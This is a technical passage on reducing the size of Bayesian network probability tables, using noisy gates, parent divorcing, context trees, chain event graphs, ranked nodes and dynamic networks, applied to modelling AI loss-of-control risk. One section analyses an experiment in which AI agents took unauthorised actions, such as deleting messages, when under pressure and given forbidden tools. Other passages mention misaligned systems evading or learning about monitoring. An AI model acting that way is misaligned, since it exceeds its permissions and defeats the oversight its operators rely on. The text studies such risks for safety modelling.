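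A modeller who drops a cause must also raise the leak. Pradhan, Provan and colleagues (2013) give a rule for this in *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks*, a paper from 1994. If the dropped cause is present in 10% of cases and produces the effect in 30% of those, it produces the effect in 3% of all cases, so a leak of 1% becomes 1 − 0.99 × 0.97, or about 4%. The rule assumes that the dropped cause is independent of the remaining ones. If it tends to occur with them, the new leak is too low in the rows of the probability table where several causes are present.

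### Effects with several levels

Many harms have degrees, and noisy-OR handles only presence and absence. Noisy-MAX extends it to variables with ordered levels, the lowest of which means "absent". Each cause independently produces some level of the effect, and the highest of these becomes the actual level. The effect therefore stays at or below level $x$ only if every cause keeps it there:

$$P(X \le x) = \prod_{i} P(X \le x \mid \text{only cause } i \text{ is active}).$$

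Suppose one cause alone leads to no incident in 50% of cases, a minor one in 30% and a major one in 20%, and a second cause alone does so in 60%, 30% and 10% of cases. With both present, the chance of no incident is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%, and the chance of at most a minor incident is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. The chance of a minor incident is therefore 72% − 30% = 42%, and the chance of a major one is 100% − 72% = 28%.

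Li, Poupart and van Beek (2011) give the number of parameters as $(d-1)^2 n$ for $n$ parents when all variables have $d$ levels. With five parents and three levels, this is 20 numbers, or 22 with a leak, instead of 486.

The saving depends on a restriction that Henrion points out in the apple model, where three disorders that each cause moderate tissue damage still cause only moderate damage together. This could be a serious error for AI incidents. Three minor failures, such as a leaked password, an unread alert and a slow response, could combine into a major breach, but noisy-MAX gives that breach no probability beyond what each failure could cause alone.

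### How well the gates fit medical models

Medicine has used these gates the longest. Pradhan and colleagues used noisy-MAX to build the CPCS (Computer-based Patient Case Simulation) network, which covers diseases of the liver and bile ducts. It has 448 variables and 908 arrows, and its diseases have four levels from absent to severe. A four-level variable with five four-level parents would need 3,072 parameters in a full table, but only 48 with noisy-MAX, including three for the leak.

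The team had to assess just over 560 probabilities. These were the base rates of 74 predisposing factors and the leaks of all the other variables. The team converted the strengths of the arrows from frequency scores in an older medical knowledge base, so the count of 560 excludes much of the expert work behind the network. Nobody has such a knowledge base for AI incidents, so an AI modeller would have to elicit the strengths from experts as well.

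The CPCS network shows that noisy-MAX makes a large model feasible, but testing the accuracy of noisy-MAX requires full tables for comparison. Zagorecki and Druzdzel wrote an algorithm that finds the noisy-MAX gate closest to an existing table, and applied it to three practical networks. *On tensor rank of conditional probability tables in Bayesian networks* (Vomlel and Tichavský, 2014) reports that the gate fitted up to half of the tables surprisingly well in two of the three networks.

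Vomlel and Tichavský also searched 492 tables from 15 networks for any kind of simple multiplicative structure. About 40% were within 0.001 of a table built from two products, a family that includes noisy-OR and noisy-AND. Tables of random numbers couldn't be simplified this way, so the structure comes from the subject matter or the habits of the people who filled in the tables.

This is encouraging, but at least half of the tables in the three networks did not fit noisy-MAX well. The algorithm also fitted its parameters to the whole table, which a modeller starting from scratch does not have. A modeller who asks only about single causes will usually get a worse fit to the remaining rows.

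Anand and Downs, in *An Empirical Validation of Recursive Noisy OR (RNOR) Rule for Asthma Prediction*, tested noisy-OR on patient outcomes. They trained a network on 11,000 children's records, but most rows of the asthma table still had no matching cases. They replaced the table with a noisy-OR and tested both versions on 5,187 other children. The full table ranked a child who developed asthma above one who didn't 72.6% of the time, compared with 69.7% for noisy-OR and 50% for guessing. The loss is small, but the measure covers only ranking, so a model that halved every child's risk would get the same score.

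Woudenberg and van der Gaag (2015), in *Propagation effects of model-calculated probability values in Bayesian networks*, show that careless use of noisy-OR can produce poorly calibrated probabilities. They also identify conditions under which the errors have little effect on a network's output, so a modeller can sometimes justify using noisy-OR even where its assumptions are false.

### Causes that need each other

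Noisy-AND comes from applying the noisy-OR argument to whatever prevents the harm. Start from the row with every cause at its worst and call its probability the top value, $T$. Now suppose that each cause in a milder state has its own independent chance of blocking the harm. The harm occurs only if nothing blocks it, so the chances of not being blocked multiply:

$$P(\text{harm}) = T \times \prod_{i} m_i.$$

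The multiplier $m_i$ is 1 if cause $i$ is at its worst, and otherwise 1 minus the chance that its milder state blocks the harm. An expert who can't judge a multiplier directly can estimate the probability of harm in the row where only that cause is milder, and the modeller then divides that estimate by the top value. If monitoring reduces a 40% risk to 8%, its multiplier is 0.2.

The loss-of-control table needs the top value, two multipliers for capability and one for each of the other four causes, for a total of seven. With invented numbers and a top value of 40%:

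| Milder state | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| No misaligned goal | 0.1 |
| Medium capability | 0.5 |
| Low capability | 0.1 |
| Narrow access | 0.3 |
| Monitoring works | 0.2 |
| Shutdown comes in time | 0.5 |

A misaligned system with medium capability, narrow access, working monitoring and a late shutdown has a risk of 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 1.2%. With every cause at its mildest, the risk is 0.012%. A strict AND gate is the special case in which all the multipliers are zero.

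*Intelligent tutoring systems by Bayesian nets with noisy gates* (2024) treats noisy-OR and noisy-AND as one family, in which the leak is an extra parent that is always active. In a noisy-OR, this parent is an unlisted cause that raises the risk, whereas in a noisy-AND it is an unlisted obstacle that lowers the risk, which is why the top value can be less than 100%. The multiplying form therefore does not account for unlisted routes to harm. Accounting for them takes an eighth number and, as with event chains, makes the most difference where the other risks are small.

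Noisy-AND also assumes that each safeguard reduces the risk by the same factor whatever the other conditions are. Monitoring probably works better on a weak system than on a highly capable one. If experts judge its effect on the highly capable system, as the top row requires, the model will understate how much monitoring helps with weak systems and overstate the risk from them.

Noisy-AND's errors are safer than noisy-OR's because they fall further from the worst row. Noisy-OR extrapolates from expert judgments of the mildest rows to the worst ones, while noisy-AND starts from judgments of the worst row and its neighbours. The drawback of noisy-AND is that experts have to judge the worst row directly, with no cases to recall.

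### A test on measured AI data

*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) provides a complete table of measured probabilities for loss of control, which is rare in this field. In the experiment, five AI models worked as agents on six kinds of task, such as sorting a mailbox or preparing a software release, using simulated tools and data. A run counted as loss of control if the agent took an unauthorised action that had an effect in the simulation, such as deleting messages without permission. This is a mild form of loss of control, far from a lasting inability to stop a system.

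They varied three conditions independently:

- pressure (P): the task is urgent, for example because of a release deadline
- degraded constraints (D): an automatic summary replaces the agent's history and leaves out what the agent must not do
- unsafe opportunity (O): a tool for the forbidden action becomes available, although a permitted way to proceed still exists

Each of the eight combinations had 150 runs, for a total of 1,200. Ying and colleagues don't list the eight pooled rates, but they can be worked out from the totals they publish. For example, 106 of the 600 high-pressure runs ended in loss of control. Of these, 91 had both degraded constraints and an unsafe opportunity, and none lacked the opportunity. The remaining 15 must come from the 150 runs with high pressure and an unsafe opportunity but intact constraints, a rate of 10.0%. The measured column below lists the rates derived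 this way, and the other two columns list the rates each gate gives.

| P | D | O | Measured | Noisy-OR | Multiplying form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| yes | no | no | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| no | yes | no | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| yes | yes | no | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| no | no | yes | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.1% |
| yes | no | yes | 10.0% | 8.7% | 10.0% |
| no | yes | yes | 49.3% | 8.7% | 49.3% |
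| yes | yes | yes | 60.7% | 8.7% | 60.7% |

The noisy-OR uses the row with no causes and the three rows with a single cause. Pressure alone and degraded constraints alone never led to loss of control, so both get a strength of zero. The noisy-OR therefore gives an 8.7% probability of loss of control whenever there is an opportunity. This is too low by a factor of seven in the most dangerous row.

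Different strengths wouldn't solve the problem. To match the average of 55% for degraded constraints with an opportunity, degraded constraints would need a strength of about 50%. The gate would then predict loss of control in about half of the runs with degraded constraints and no opportunity, but it occurred in none of those 300 runs.

The multiplying form also uses four numbers: a top value of 60.7% and multipliers of 0.81 without pressure, 0.16 with intact constraints and 0 without an opportunity. For the one nonzero row it was not fitted to, it predicts 8.1% (0.607 × 0.81 × 0.16, before rounding the multipliers), compared with a measured 8.7%. The average total variation distance per row is 0.12 for noisy-OR and less than 0.001 for the multiplying form.

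The test is less demanding than it looks in the table. The four rows without an opportunity are zero by definition, because an agent can't take a forbidden action that isn't available. Only the remaining row is a real test, and its 8.7% comes from just 13 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 14%.

Pooling also hides large differences. With degraded constraints and an opportunity, pressure raised the rate from 37% to 63% for one model and lowered it from 87% to 80% for another. The rates also varied widely between tasks. Even if every model followed the multiplying form, their average might not follow it exactly.

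The multipliers also do not carry over to other tasks. In ten other domains, all with pressure and an opportunity, the rate was 62% with degraded constraints and zero in 250 runs with intact ones. The multiplier for intact constraints in those domains would be 0 instead of 0.16. These results still favour noisy-AND over noisy-OR, but they are a reason not to copy the numbers into a model of real deployments.

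A modeller can tell which gate suits a pair of causes by asking one extra question. Agosta (2013), in *"Conditional Inter-Causally Independent" node distributions*, proves that under noisy-OR the probability with both causes plus the probability with neither is always less than the sum of the two single-cause probabilities. Under the multiplying form it is always greater, unless one of the causes makes no difference. For degraded constraints and opportunity, averaged over pressure, 55% + 0% is greater than 0% + 9.3%, which points to noisy-AND. For the apple trees, 90% + 10% is less than 60% + 80%, which points to noisy-OR. If the multiplying form is fitted to the other three apple-tree rows, it predicts late growth in 53% of trees with neither a warm autumn nor late pruning, but the expert said 10%.

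### Causes that weaken each other

Neither a noisy-OR nor a noisy-AND gate can represent a cause that raises the risk by itself but lowers it in combination with another. For example, two attackers inside the same network might lower the risk by exposing each other. Anand and Downs distinguish this *inhibition* from *interference*, in which an additional cause still raises the risk, but by less than noisy-OR predicts.

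Recursive noisy-OR, which Lemmer and Gossink proposed in 2004, lets experts correct the gate wherever they know something about a combination. For three causes, write $q$ for the probability that the effect stays absent. The rule is

$$q_{ABC} = \frac{q_{AB} \times q_{AC} \times q_{BC}}{q_A \times q_B \times q_C}.$$

Experts estimate probabilities for the pairs of causes they have views on, and ordinary noisy-OR fills in the rest. Suppose three causes, A, B and C, each have a 20% chance of producing the effect alone. Noisy-OR gives 36% for any pair and 49% for all three. If an expert says that A and B together give 60%, the rule raises the figure for all three to 68%.

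In the agent experiment, adding the measured rate for degraded constraints combined with an opportunity raises the prediction for the worst row from 8.7% to 49.3%. Adding the other two pairs raises it only to 50.1%, still well below the measured 60.7%. With all three pairs included, the rule uses seven of the eight rows, whereas the multiplying form needed four.

The rule can produce impossible probabilities when causes inhibit each other. For example, if each of three causes alone gives the effect a 50% probability and any two together give it 30%, the rule gives −174% for all three together. Anand and Downs got impossible values in their asthma data and used ordinary noisy-OR for those rows. This version scored 72.4% on the ranking test, compared with 72.6% for the full table, but its lead over ordinary noisy-OR was not statistically significant. A modeller can use the impossible values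 to find where causes inhibit each other.

*An intercausal cancellation model for Bayesian-network engineering* (Woudenberg, Van Der Gaag and Rademaker, 2015) presents a gate for causes that cancel each other's effects and applies it in pharmacology. The gate keeps the practical advantages of noisy-OR, including the small number of questions for experts. Woudenberg et al. developed it after finding that careless use of noisy-OR can substantially reduce a network's performance in such fields.

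For AI, safeguards are the most common opposing influence. The DeMorgan gate, which Maaskant and Druzdzel, in *An Independence of Causal Interactions Model for Opposing Influences*, propose, handles them by combining both noisy gates. A noisy-OR with a leak gives the probability that some cause starts the harm, and each active safeguard or missing requirement then multiplies the result:

$$P(\text{harm}) = \Big[1 - (1 - p_0)\prod_{i}(1 - p_i)\Big] \times \prod_{j}(1 - b_j),$$

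where $b_j$ is the chance that safeguard $j$ blocks the harm. With a leak of 1%, a misaligned goal at 10% and lost instructions at 5%, the first part gives 15.4%. Monitoring that blocks 80% of attempts reduces this to 3.1%.

With a DeMorgan gate, experts answer 21 questions for an effect with ten parents instead of 1,024. Maaskant and Druzdzel tested the gate on 24 students, who learned a simple game by trial and error. The students then described the game's probabilities both through the gate and as a full table of 16 rows. Their answers were slightly more accurate with the gate, but the difference was not statistically significant. The game itself followed a DeMorgan gate, so the test shows that people can answer the gate's questions but doesn't show that real causes behave this way.

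The gate's weakness for AI is the assumption that a safeguard works equally well against every cause. A system with a misaligned goal may try to evade monitoring, while one that has merely lost its instructions has no reason to. Using a single blocking probability for both would understate the risk from misalignment. Drury and colleagues relax the assumption by letting interacting parents share a mechanism, so experts judge those parents together and the rest separately.

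## Removing, grouping and reusing parts of the graph

A noisy gate keeps every cause in the table and restricts how they combine. A modeller can also change the graph itself by removing an arrow, grouping some causes under a new variable, or using the same table in several places. Much of the experts' work then shifts from estimating probabilities to discussing how the system works, which Drury and colleagues consider far less burdensome.

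### Pruning an arrow

Pruning an arrow divides the number of rows in the child's table by the number of states of the removed parent. Removing broad access halved the loss-of-control table in the first section, and removing capability instead would leave 16 parameters. Drury and colleagues suggest that experts first rate the influence of each parent, which experts find fairly easy, and that the modeller then prune only a parent with a notably low rating.

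Each remaining row stands for several original rows, so the expert has to average over a condition that is no longer in the question. Suppose one remaining row combines a 20% risk under broad access with a 2% risk under narrow access, and one deployment in ten has broad access. The right answer to the pruned question is the average, 3.8%, which is about a fifth of the risk under broad access and nearly double the risk under narrow access. An expert who pictures a system with broad access might answer 20%, about five times the average. The question should therefore include how common the dropped condition is.

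The 3.8% also becomes wrong if somebody changes how many systems get broad access. A modeller should keep the arrow from any safeguard the model is meant to help evaluate, even if experts rate the safeguard's influence as low.

### Parent divorcing

Parent divorcing groups some parents under a new intermediate variable, which takes their place in the child's table. Takikawa credits it to a 1989 paper by Olesen and colleagues. In the loss-of-control model, the modeller could group the misaligned goal with capability, and monitoring with shutdown:

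| Variable | Parents | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous attempt | misaligned goal, capability | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Control failure | monitoring fails, shutdown too late | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Incident | dangerous attempt, control failure, broad access | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 |

A dangerous attempt means the system tries a harmful action it has the skill to carry out. A control failure means the operators would not stop such an action in time. The model now needs 18 parameters instead of 48, and no question has more than three conditions. A developer could also measure the intermediate variables separately, for example by testing for attempts in a simulated environment and running shutdown drills.

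Divorcing is exact if the new variable captures everything about its parents that affects the child. The methodology part of *Bayesian Network Enhanced with Structural Reliability Methods* (2012) has an example in which three variables affect a structure's failure only through their weighted sum, so the sum can replace them without loss. But three yes/no variables with different weights can have eight different sums, and a new variable with eight states would not shorten the table. Rounding the sum to fewer levels shortens the table but loses information.

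The yes/no variable for a dangerous attempt is a very coarse summary. The incident table no longer contains the system's capability, only whether there is an attempt. If incidents almost never happen without an attempt, monitoring has to reduce the risk by the same factor at every level of capability. But experts may believe that a highly capable system is better at evading it. Suppose these are the true risks for misaligned systems with broad access and a late shutdown:

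| Capability | Monitoring fails | Monitoring works | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 30% | 0.75 |
| Medium | 20% | 4% | 0.2 |

The model allows only one ratio. Experts who judge monitoring with a medium-capability system in mind will choose 0.2, which gives a monitored high-capability system a risk of 8% instead of 30%. Experts who think of a high-capability system will choose 0.75, which gives a monitored medium-capability system a risk of 15% instead of 4%. The model keeps interactions between causes in the same pair, such as monitoring and shutdown, but loses interactions between causes in different pairs.

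The usual advice is therefore to group the parents that interact most. Capability and monitoring could share a variable called "undetected action", which needs six parameters. The incident table then has this variable and the other three causes as parents, so it has 16 rows, and the total is 22 parameters. This version can reproduce all four risks exactly, but it needs four more parameters than the first grouping.

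Logic gates can also define the intermediate variables. For example, the modeller could define a dangerous attempt as a misaligned goal AND high capability, and a control failure as failed monitoring AND a late shutdown. Experts would then only have to estimate the eight numbers in the incident table. But the model would assign the same risk to a misaligned system with medium capability as to a weak system with no misaligned goal.

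### Causes that share a mechanism

In surjective independence of causal influences, Drury and colleagues sort all the parents into groups and give each group one hidden mechanism. Parents in the same group can interact in any way, but the groups act independently. In the version closest to noisy-OR, a fixed rule such as AND or OR then combines the mechanisms. With one parent in each group, the model is ordinary independence of causal influence, and with all the parents in one group, it is no simpler than the full table.

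For loss of control, one group could contain the goal, capability and monitoring, with 12 parameters. Its mechanism operates if the system takes a harmful step that nobody notices. The other group contains access and shutdown, with four parameters, and its mechanism operates if such a step causes damage before anybody can stop it. An incident requires both mechanisms, so its probability is the product of their probabilities. If the second mechanism operates half the time under broad access and a late shutdown, probabilities of 80%, 60%, 40% and 8% for the first reproduce the four risks above. The model has 16 parameters, fewer than either version of divorcing with estimated intermediate variables. It can't represent interactions between the groups, so a late shutdown has to raise the risk by the same factor for weak and highly capable systems.

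These two mechanisms have a plain meaning, but Drury and colleagues acknowledge that a mechanism need not represent anything in the real world, which makes questions about its probability ambiguous. They recommend starting with a fixed gate inside each group and a table of probabilities for the mechanisms' joint effect. For example, either heavy rain or strong wind may be enough to reduce foraging by honeybees, so an OR gate can combine them. The modeller adds probabilities inside the groups only if experts find the gates too rigid.

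### A comparison on health records

Drury and colleagues compared five methods on one table from their cardiovascular network. The child is whether a person has anxiety, and its parents are depression, hypertension, sex and sleep duration. Sleep duration has three levels and the others have two, so the table has 24 rows and 24 parameters, which the network's builders had learned from about 205,000 health records. For each method, Drury and colleagues looked for the version with the lowest summed total variation distance from this table:

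| Method | Parameters kept | Summed distance | Average error per row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning one parent | 12 | 0.6487 | 2.7 percentage points |
| Divorcing two parents | 8 | 0.5072 | 2.1 points |
| One deterministic summary variable | 2 | 1.2693 | 5.3 points |
| Independent influences | 9 | 0.5520 | 2.3 points |
| Surjective independence | 14 | 0.3700 | 1.5 points |

The summary variable sorts all 24 combinations into two classes by a fixed rule, and each class has its own probability. Ignoring the parents and using the best single probability for every row would give an average error of 9.2 points. Divorcing removes more than three quarters of that error with eight parameters.

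In Drury and colleagues' own scores, divorcing had a smaller error than independent influences, and it needed one fewer parameter, although they write that independent influences performed better. The gap in error is only 0.2 points on a single table, so it is weak evidence of which would do better elsewhere.

All five scores are best cases, because Drury and colleagues chose the structure, the combination rule and every probability to fit a table they already had. Experts would have to choose them without the table. The parameter counts also don't include the work of finding the rule. The summary variable needs only two probabilities, but finding its rule means choosing among more than eight million ways to sort the 24 rows into two classes.

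Errors in some individual rows are larger than the averages. The mean probability of anxiety in the table is 14%. For men with depression who sleep less than six hours and don't have hypertension, divorcing gives 20% instead of the table's 10%. For women with hypertension but no depression who sleep more than nine hours, independent influences give 16% instead of 30%. Pruning depression, which was the best parent to prune, also does badly in this second row. It gives 19% for all women with hypertension and long sleep, while the table has 30% for those without depression and 9% for those with it. So a parent with little influence overall can still matter a lot in a few rows.

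Divorcing did well partly because it kept some rows of the table unchanged. The best version grouped hypertension with long sleep through an AND gate. Four of its eight parameters reproduce the four rows in which both are present, including the three highest probabilities in the table. Each of the other four parameters covers five rows. A model of AI risk could similarly keep separate numbers for the most dangerous combinations of factors and group the rest.

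Two of those four rows have a probability of exactly 50%. The network's builders used a uniform prior, which gives 50% to any row without matching records, so these two rows may have had none. If so, the 205,000 records did not cover all 24 rows of the table, and part of divorcing's good score comes from copying a default value.

### When one condition makes the others irrelevant

Pruning removes a cause from every row, but sometimes a cause is irrelevant only under certain conditions. If a system has no way to affect anything outside its own program, its goal and its operators' monitoring may make no difference to the risk. Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (2013), in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, a paper from 1996, define this formally. A child $X$ is independent of a parent $Y$ in the context $c$ if

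$$P(X \mid c, Y) = P(X \mid c)$$

for that particular $c$, even if $Y$ matters in other contexts. In their example with three yes/no parents, one state of the first parent makes the other two irrelevant. Four of the eight rows then share one probability, so the table needs five parameters.

A modeller can find such contexts by drawing the table as a tree and asking at each branch which causes still matter. Suppose that in the loss-of-control table, "narrow access" means the system can only return text to a user, and experts judge that the other causes then make no difference. They also judge that a low-capability system has the same small risk whatever its goal and safeguards. If monitoring fails, nobody knows a shutdown is needed, so its timing doesn't matter.

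| Context | Rows covered | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow access | 24 | 1 |
| Broad access, low capability | 8 | 1 |
| Broad access, medium or high capability, monitoring fails | 8 | 4 |
| Broad access, medium or high capability, monitoring works | 8 | 8 |

The tree needs 14 parameters instead of 48 and keeps every interaction in the most dangerous rows. It also removes the puzzling row about a late shutdown of a harmless system, described in the first section. Boutilier and colleagues consider trees particularly easy to elicit from experts because the branches read like rules. By the mid-1990s, at least two commercial programs let users enter such shortcuts directly.

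The order of a tree's branches limits which shortcuts it can show. Some tables that can be described briefly in words need a very large tree.

The tree introduces no error if experts are right about which causes are irrelevant. If they are only roughly right, the errors fall in the merged rows, which may cover most deployments. If one system in ten has broad access, as assumed earlier, the single number for narrow access covers 90% of deployments. If experts enter 0.01% for that number when the true average is 0.1%, the model misses about eight incidents per 10,000 deployments. The row with every cause at its worst covers only one deployment in 50,000, so it can contribute at most 0.2 incidents per 10,000. A low-risk context therefore needs a careful estimate, and experts should ask whether a system could cause harm through text alone or gain access that nobody gave it.

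### Chain event graphs

A chain event graph applies the same idea to a whole sequence of events. Walley, Shenvi and colleagues (2022), in *cegpy*, a paper on software for building these graphs, start from an event tree like those in nuclear safety. They compare the points at which the tree branches:

- Two points belong to the same *stage* if their next steps have the same probabilities. Experts then have to estimate these only once.
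- Two points are in the same *position* if everything that can follow is also the same. The modeller then merges them into one node, which makes the graph smaller but saves no further estimates.

All the endpoints merge into one final node. The event chains from the second section are an extreme case, in which every failed step leads straight to that node.

Walley and colleagues use the example of a programme to prevent falls among people over 65. Staff assess some people, refer those at high risk to a clinic, and treat everyone they refer and some of the other people they assess. Nobody is referred or treated without an assessment. A Bayesian network with a variable for each step would still have rows in its probability tables for people who were referred without an assessment, but the event tree has no branch for them.

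*Causal chain event graphs for remedial maintenance* (Yu and Smith, 2022) applies the method to bushings, insulating parts of electrical transformers. Yu and Smith drew an event tree from an investigation report, with causes first, then symptoms, then whether the equipment failed. The tree has 17 branching points, each with its own set of probabilities. They reduced these to nine stages using assumptions an engineer might make. For example, they assumed that once a condition outside the machine has harmed it, the chance of failure doesn't depend on which condition it was.

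Merging can also apply to only some levels of a variable, which *Bayesian Causal Effect Estimation for Categorical Data using Staged Tree Models* (2025) lists as partial independence. For example, low and medium capability might share one probability when monitoring works, while high capability has a separate one.

Event trees suit experts who think in stories. *Customised Structural Elicitation* (2018) draws one from an expert's account of how applicants move through a benefits system, then merges the equivalent parts. Scenarios of cyber attack or AI takeover similarly have different routes that involve different steps. But the tree grows exponentially before merging, so somebody has to check many branches for equivalence.

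### One fragment for many systems

A modeller can also reuse the same numbers. *Object-Oriented Bayesian Networks* (Koller and Pfeffer, 2013, originally from 1997) borrows the idea of a class from programming. A class is a network fragment that the modeller defines once and copies wherever it applies. The application part of *Bayesian Network Enhanced with Structural Reliability Methods* (2012) uses one "bridge" class for three bridges in an earthquake zone. Each copy takes the strength of local shaking as input and passes the bridge's condition to a model of the transport network.

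A company with 20 similar AI deployments could reuse the divorced loss-of-control model in the same way, with 18 parameters instead of 360. If some deployments have better safeguards, a subclass can replace the four-parameter table for control failure and keep the other tables, for a total of 22 parameters.

Copying a fragment also copies its errors. Suppose the causal model assigns each deployment a 1% risk but the true risk is 2%. With 20 independent deployments, the true chance of at least one incident is 33%, but the model's estimate is 18%. If each deployment were estimated separately, some estimates might be too high and others too low, so the errors would partly cancel out. Copied estimates are all wrong in the same direction. Deployments with identical tables also may not be independent, since they may share a hidden cause, such as the same AI model.

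Reuse works better if the modeller separates what is common from what is specific. *Dynamic Bayesian Networks, Elicitation and Data Embedding for Secure Environments* (Drury and Smith, 2024) describes a library of models of criminal plots for police. Plots of the same type share a graph and many table entries. Some entries follow from logic, such as the zero probability that somebody who has abandoned a plot resumes it. The probabilities of moving from one phase to the next also depend on the suspect's intent and capability and on the defences, so police have to judge them for each case.

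### The same table at every time step

A dynamic Bayesian network reuses a fragment of the graph at each time step. *Discovering the Hidden Structure of Complex Dynamic Systems* (2013) describes its two parts, an initial network for the starting state and a transition network for the change from one step to the next. This structure relies on the assumptions that the next state depends only on the current one (the Markov assumption) and that the transition probabilities stay the same at every step (stationarity).

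Suppose an AI system is in one of three states each month: within its limits, outside them without anyone noticing, or shut down. The number of parameters for a year depends on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3¹² − 1 | 531,440 |
| Markov | 2 + 11 × 6 | 68 |
| Markov and stationarity | 2 + 6 | 8 |

Reliability engineers use these networks for structures that wear out. *Probabilistic Hazard Analysis Framework with Stochastic Optimal Control for Deteriorating Civil Infrastructure* (2026) models structures that corrode and suffer earthquake damage. In the model, earthquake damage depends on the current level of corrosion, but not on how the structure reached it. The model also assumes that earthquake damage doesn't speed up corrosion, although an extra arrow could add this effect.

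The Markov assumption fails if the current state leaves out something important about the past. After a failed attack, a firm's network may be back to normal, but the attacker has learned how its defences work. A model whose only states are "secure" and "breached" would give the next attempt the same chance of success as the first. Adding a state for "attacker knows the defences" fixes this but makes the transition table larger.

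Assuming stationarity is an even bigger problem for AI. Suppose the monthly chance of a successful attack starts at 1% and grows by a tenth each month as AI improves. Over two years, the chance of at least one success is about 60%, but a model that keeps the 1% fixed gives 21%. If defenders improve faster than attackers, the fixed model overestimates the risk instead. Jackson and colleagues similarly criticize existing cyber risk frameworks, which were designed for human attackers with fairly stable characteristics and cannot represent rapid changes in capability.

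One remedy is to make the changing quantity a variable. If AI capability is a parent in the transition network, the table can stay fixed while capability rises, but experts have to judge the risk at capability levels that no system has reached. Another remedy is to use different tables for different periods. *Bayesian Network Models for Incomplete and Dynamic Data* (2019) describes models with change-points, at which the probabilities change but the graph stays the same. In the three-state example, a change-point at the release of a much stronger AI model would add six parameters. The transition rule can also depend on which process is under way. *Timing anthropogenic stressors to mitigate their impact on marine ecosystem resilience* uses several rules because an ecosystem's decline and its recovery work differently. An organisation's recovery from a cyber attack may likewise need its own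 table.

Transitions can also change when somebody reacts to a safeguard. Drury and Smith point out that suspects may change their methods if they can foresee a police intervention, but will otherwise keep to their usual ones. The same applies to attackers who learn about a new filter, and perhaps to a misaligned system that learns how its operators monitor it. A transition table from before the safeguard would then overstate how much the safeguard helps. To avoid this, the modeller can ask experts to judge the affected transitions again for each visible safeguard, or add a variable for what the attacker or the AI system knows about the safeguard.

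## Ranked nodes for variables with ordered levels

An intermediate variable that groups several causes is often a matter of degree, like the quality of an operator's oversight of an AI system. Suppose oversight quality has five levels, from very low to very high, and three parents with the same five levels: monitoring coverage (how much of the system's activity the operator sees), staff skill and response speed. The table for oversight quality has 125 rows and needs 500 parameters. If the modeller treats all four variables as ranked nodes, in which each level stands for a range on a scale from 0 to 1, they can fill in the table using only three weights and a variance.

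### From levels to probabilities

Fenton, Neil and Galan Caballero published the method in 2007 in *Using Ranked Nodes to Model Qualitative Judgments in Bayesian Networks*, after years of building models of software defects, safety and operational risk. In one project, engineers at a telecoms company filled in a table by hand showing how likely each level of testing effectiveness was, given the quality of the staff and of the testing process. They kept going back to change earlier answers, which often made the table worse. In the finished table, the most likely effectiveness for medium-quality staff was high with a low-quality process, but only moderate with a very high-quality one. The engineers had a simple rule in mind, an average weighted towards staff quality, but they couldn't apply it consistently across 125 entries.

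With ranked nodes, the experts state the rule and a computer applies it:

1. Divide the scale from 0 to 1 equally among a variable's levels. With five levels, "very low" covers 0 to 0.2, "low" covers 0.2 to 0.4, and so on.
2. Take the midpoint of each parent's range and combine these into one number, the mean $\mu$, for example with a weighted average.
3. Centre a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ (the square root of the variance) on $\mu$, cut it off at 0 and 1, and rescale it so that the total probability is one.
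4. Read off the probability that falls in each of the child's ranges.

For a level that covers the range from $a$ to $b$, this gives

$$P(\text{level}) = \frac{\Phi\left(\frac{b-\mu}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}\right)}{\Phi\left(\frac{1-\mu}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{0-\mu}{\sigma}\right)},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

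Suppose coverage has weight 3, skill 2 and speed 1. For an operator with high coverage, low skill and medium speed, the mean is (3 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.5) / 6, or 0.533. With a standard deviation of 0.1, oversight quality has a 9% chance of being low, 66% of being medium and 25% of being high. The two extreme levels have a combined chance of 0.4%. The other 124 rows can be calculated from the same three weights and standard deviation.

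Using midpoints simplifies the published algorithm. *Technical properties of Ranked Nodes Method* (Laitila and Virtanen, 2021) describes the full version, which takes several evenly spaced points from each parent's range, including both ends, calculates the child's probabilities for every combination of points, and averages the results. With five points per range, the default in the commercial software AgenaRisk, the example gives 11% low, 62% medium and 26% high. These are close to the midpoint results, but the chance of very low oversight rises from 0.04% to 0.11%. Midpoints are therefore accurate enough for checking the common levels by hand, but not the rare ones.

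A modeller can change the number of levels without asking for new weights, whereas the full oversight table would need 2,058 parameters with seven levels for every variable. Ranked nodes can also represent measurements of something nobody can observe directly. An audit score and the result of a simulated attack may both indicate oversight quality. Each indicator has oversight quality as its parent and needs only a variance, which is smaller for a more reliable indicator. Two five-level indicators need two numbers instead of 40. This assumes that their errors are independent, so the model counts the same evidence twice if one blind spot affects both.

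Ranked nodes save a lot of expert time. For a single table in a model of software safety in the nuclear industry, six experts spent 12 hours each and still supplied only 81 of the 324 entries. Fenton and colleagues report that ranked nodes cut these 72 person-hours to six, and that they saved 84% of the effort for the whole model and at least 93% for a model of software defects. These figures don't measure accuracy, and Fenton and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-made tables were not "correct" either.

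### What the combining functions assume

A weighted mean lets strength in one parent make up for weakness in another. Experts don't always believe this, so Fenton and colleagues offer three alternatives. The weighted minimum is

$$\mu = \min_i \frac{w_i z_i + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j}{w_i + n - 1},$$

where $z_i$ is the position of parent $i$ on the scale, $w_i$ is its weight and $n$ is the number of parents. In other words, calculate one average per parent, in which that parent counts $w_i$ times and the others count once, and keep the lowest. The weighted maximum keeps the highest. The fourth function averages the plain minimum and the plain maximum.

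Suppose an operator's staff are very skilled and very fast but see very little of what the AI system does. Coverage is at 0.1, and the other two parents are at 0.9.

| Combining function | What it assumes | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean (weights 3, 2, 1) | Strengths offset weaknesses at a fixed rate | 0.50 (medium) |
| Weighted minimum (all weights 5) | The weakest parent matters most, and the others help a little | 0.33 (low) |
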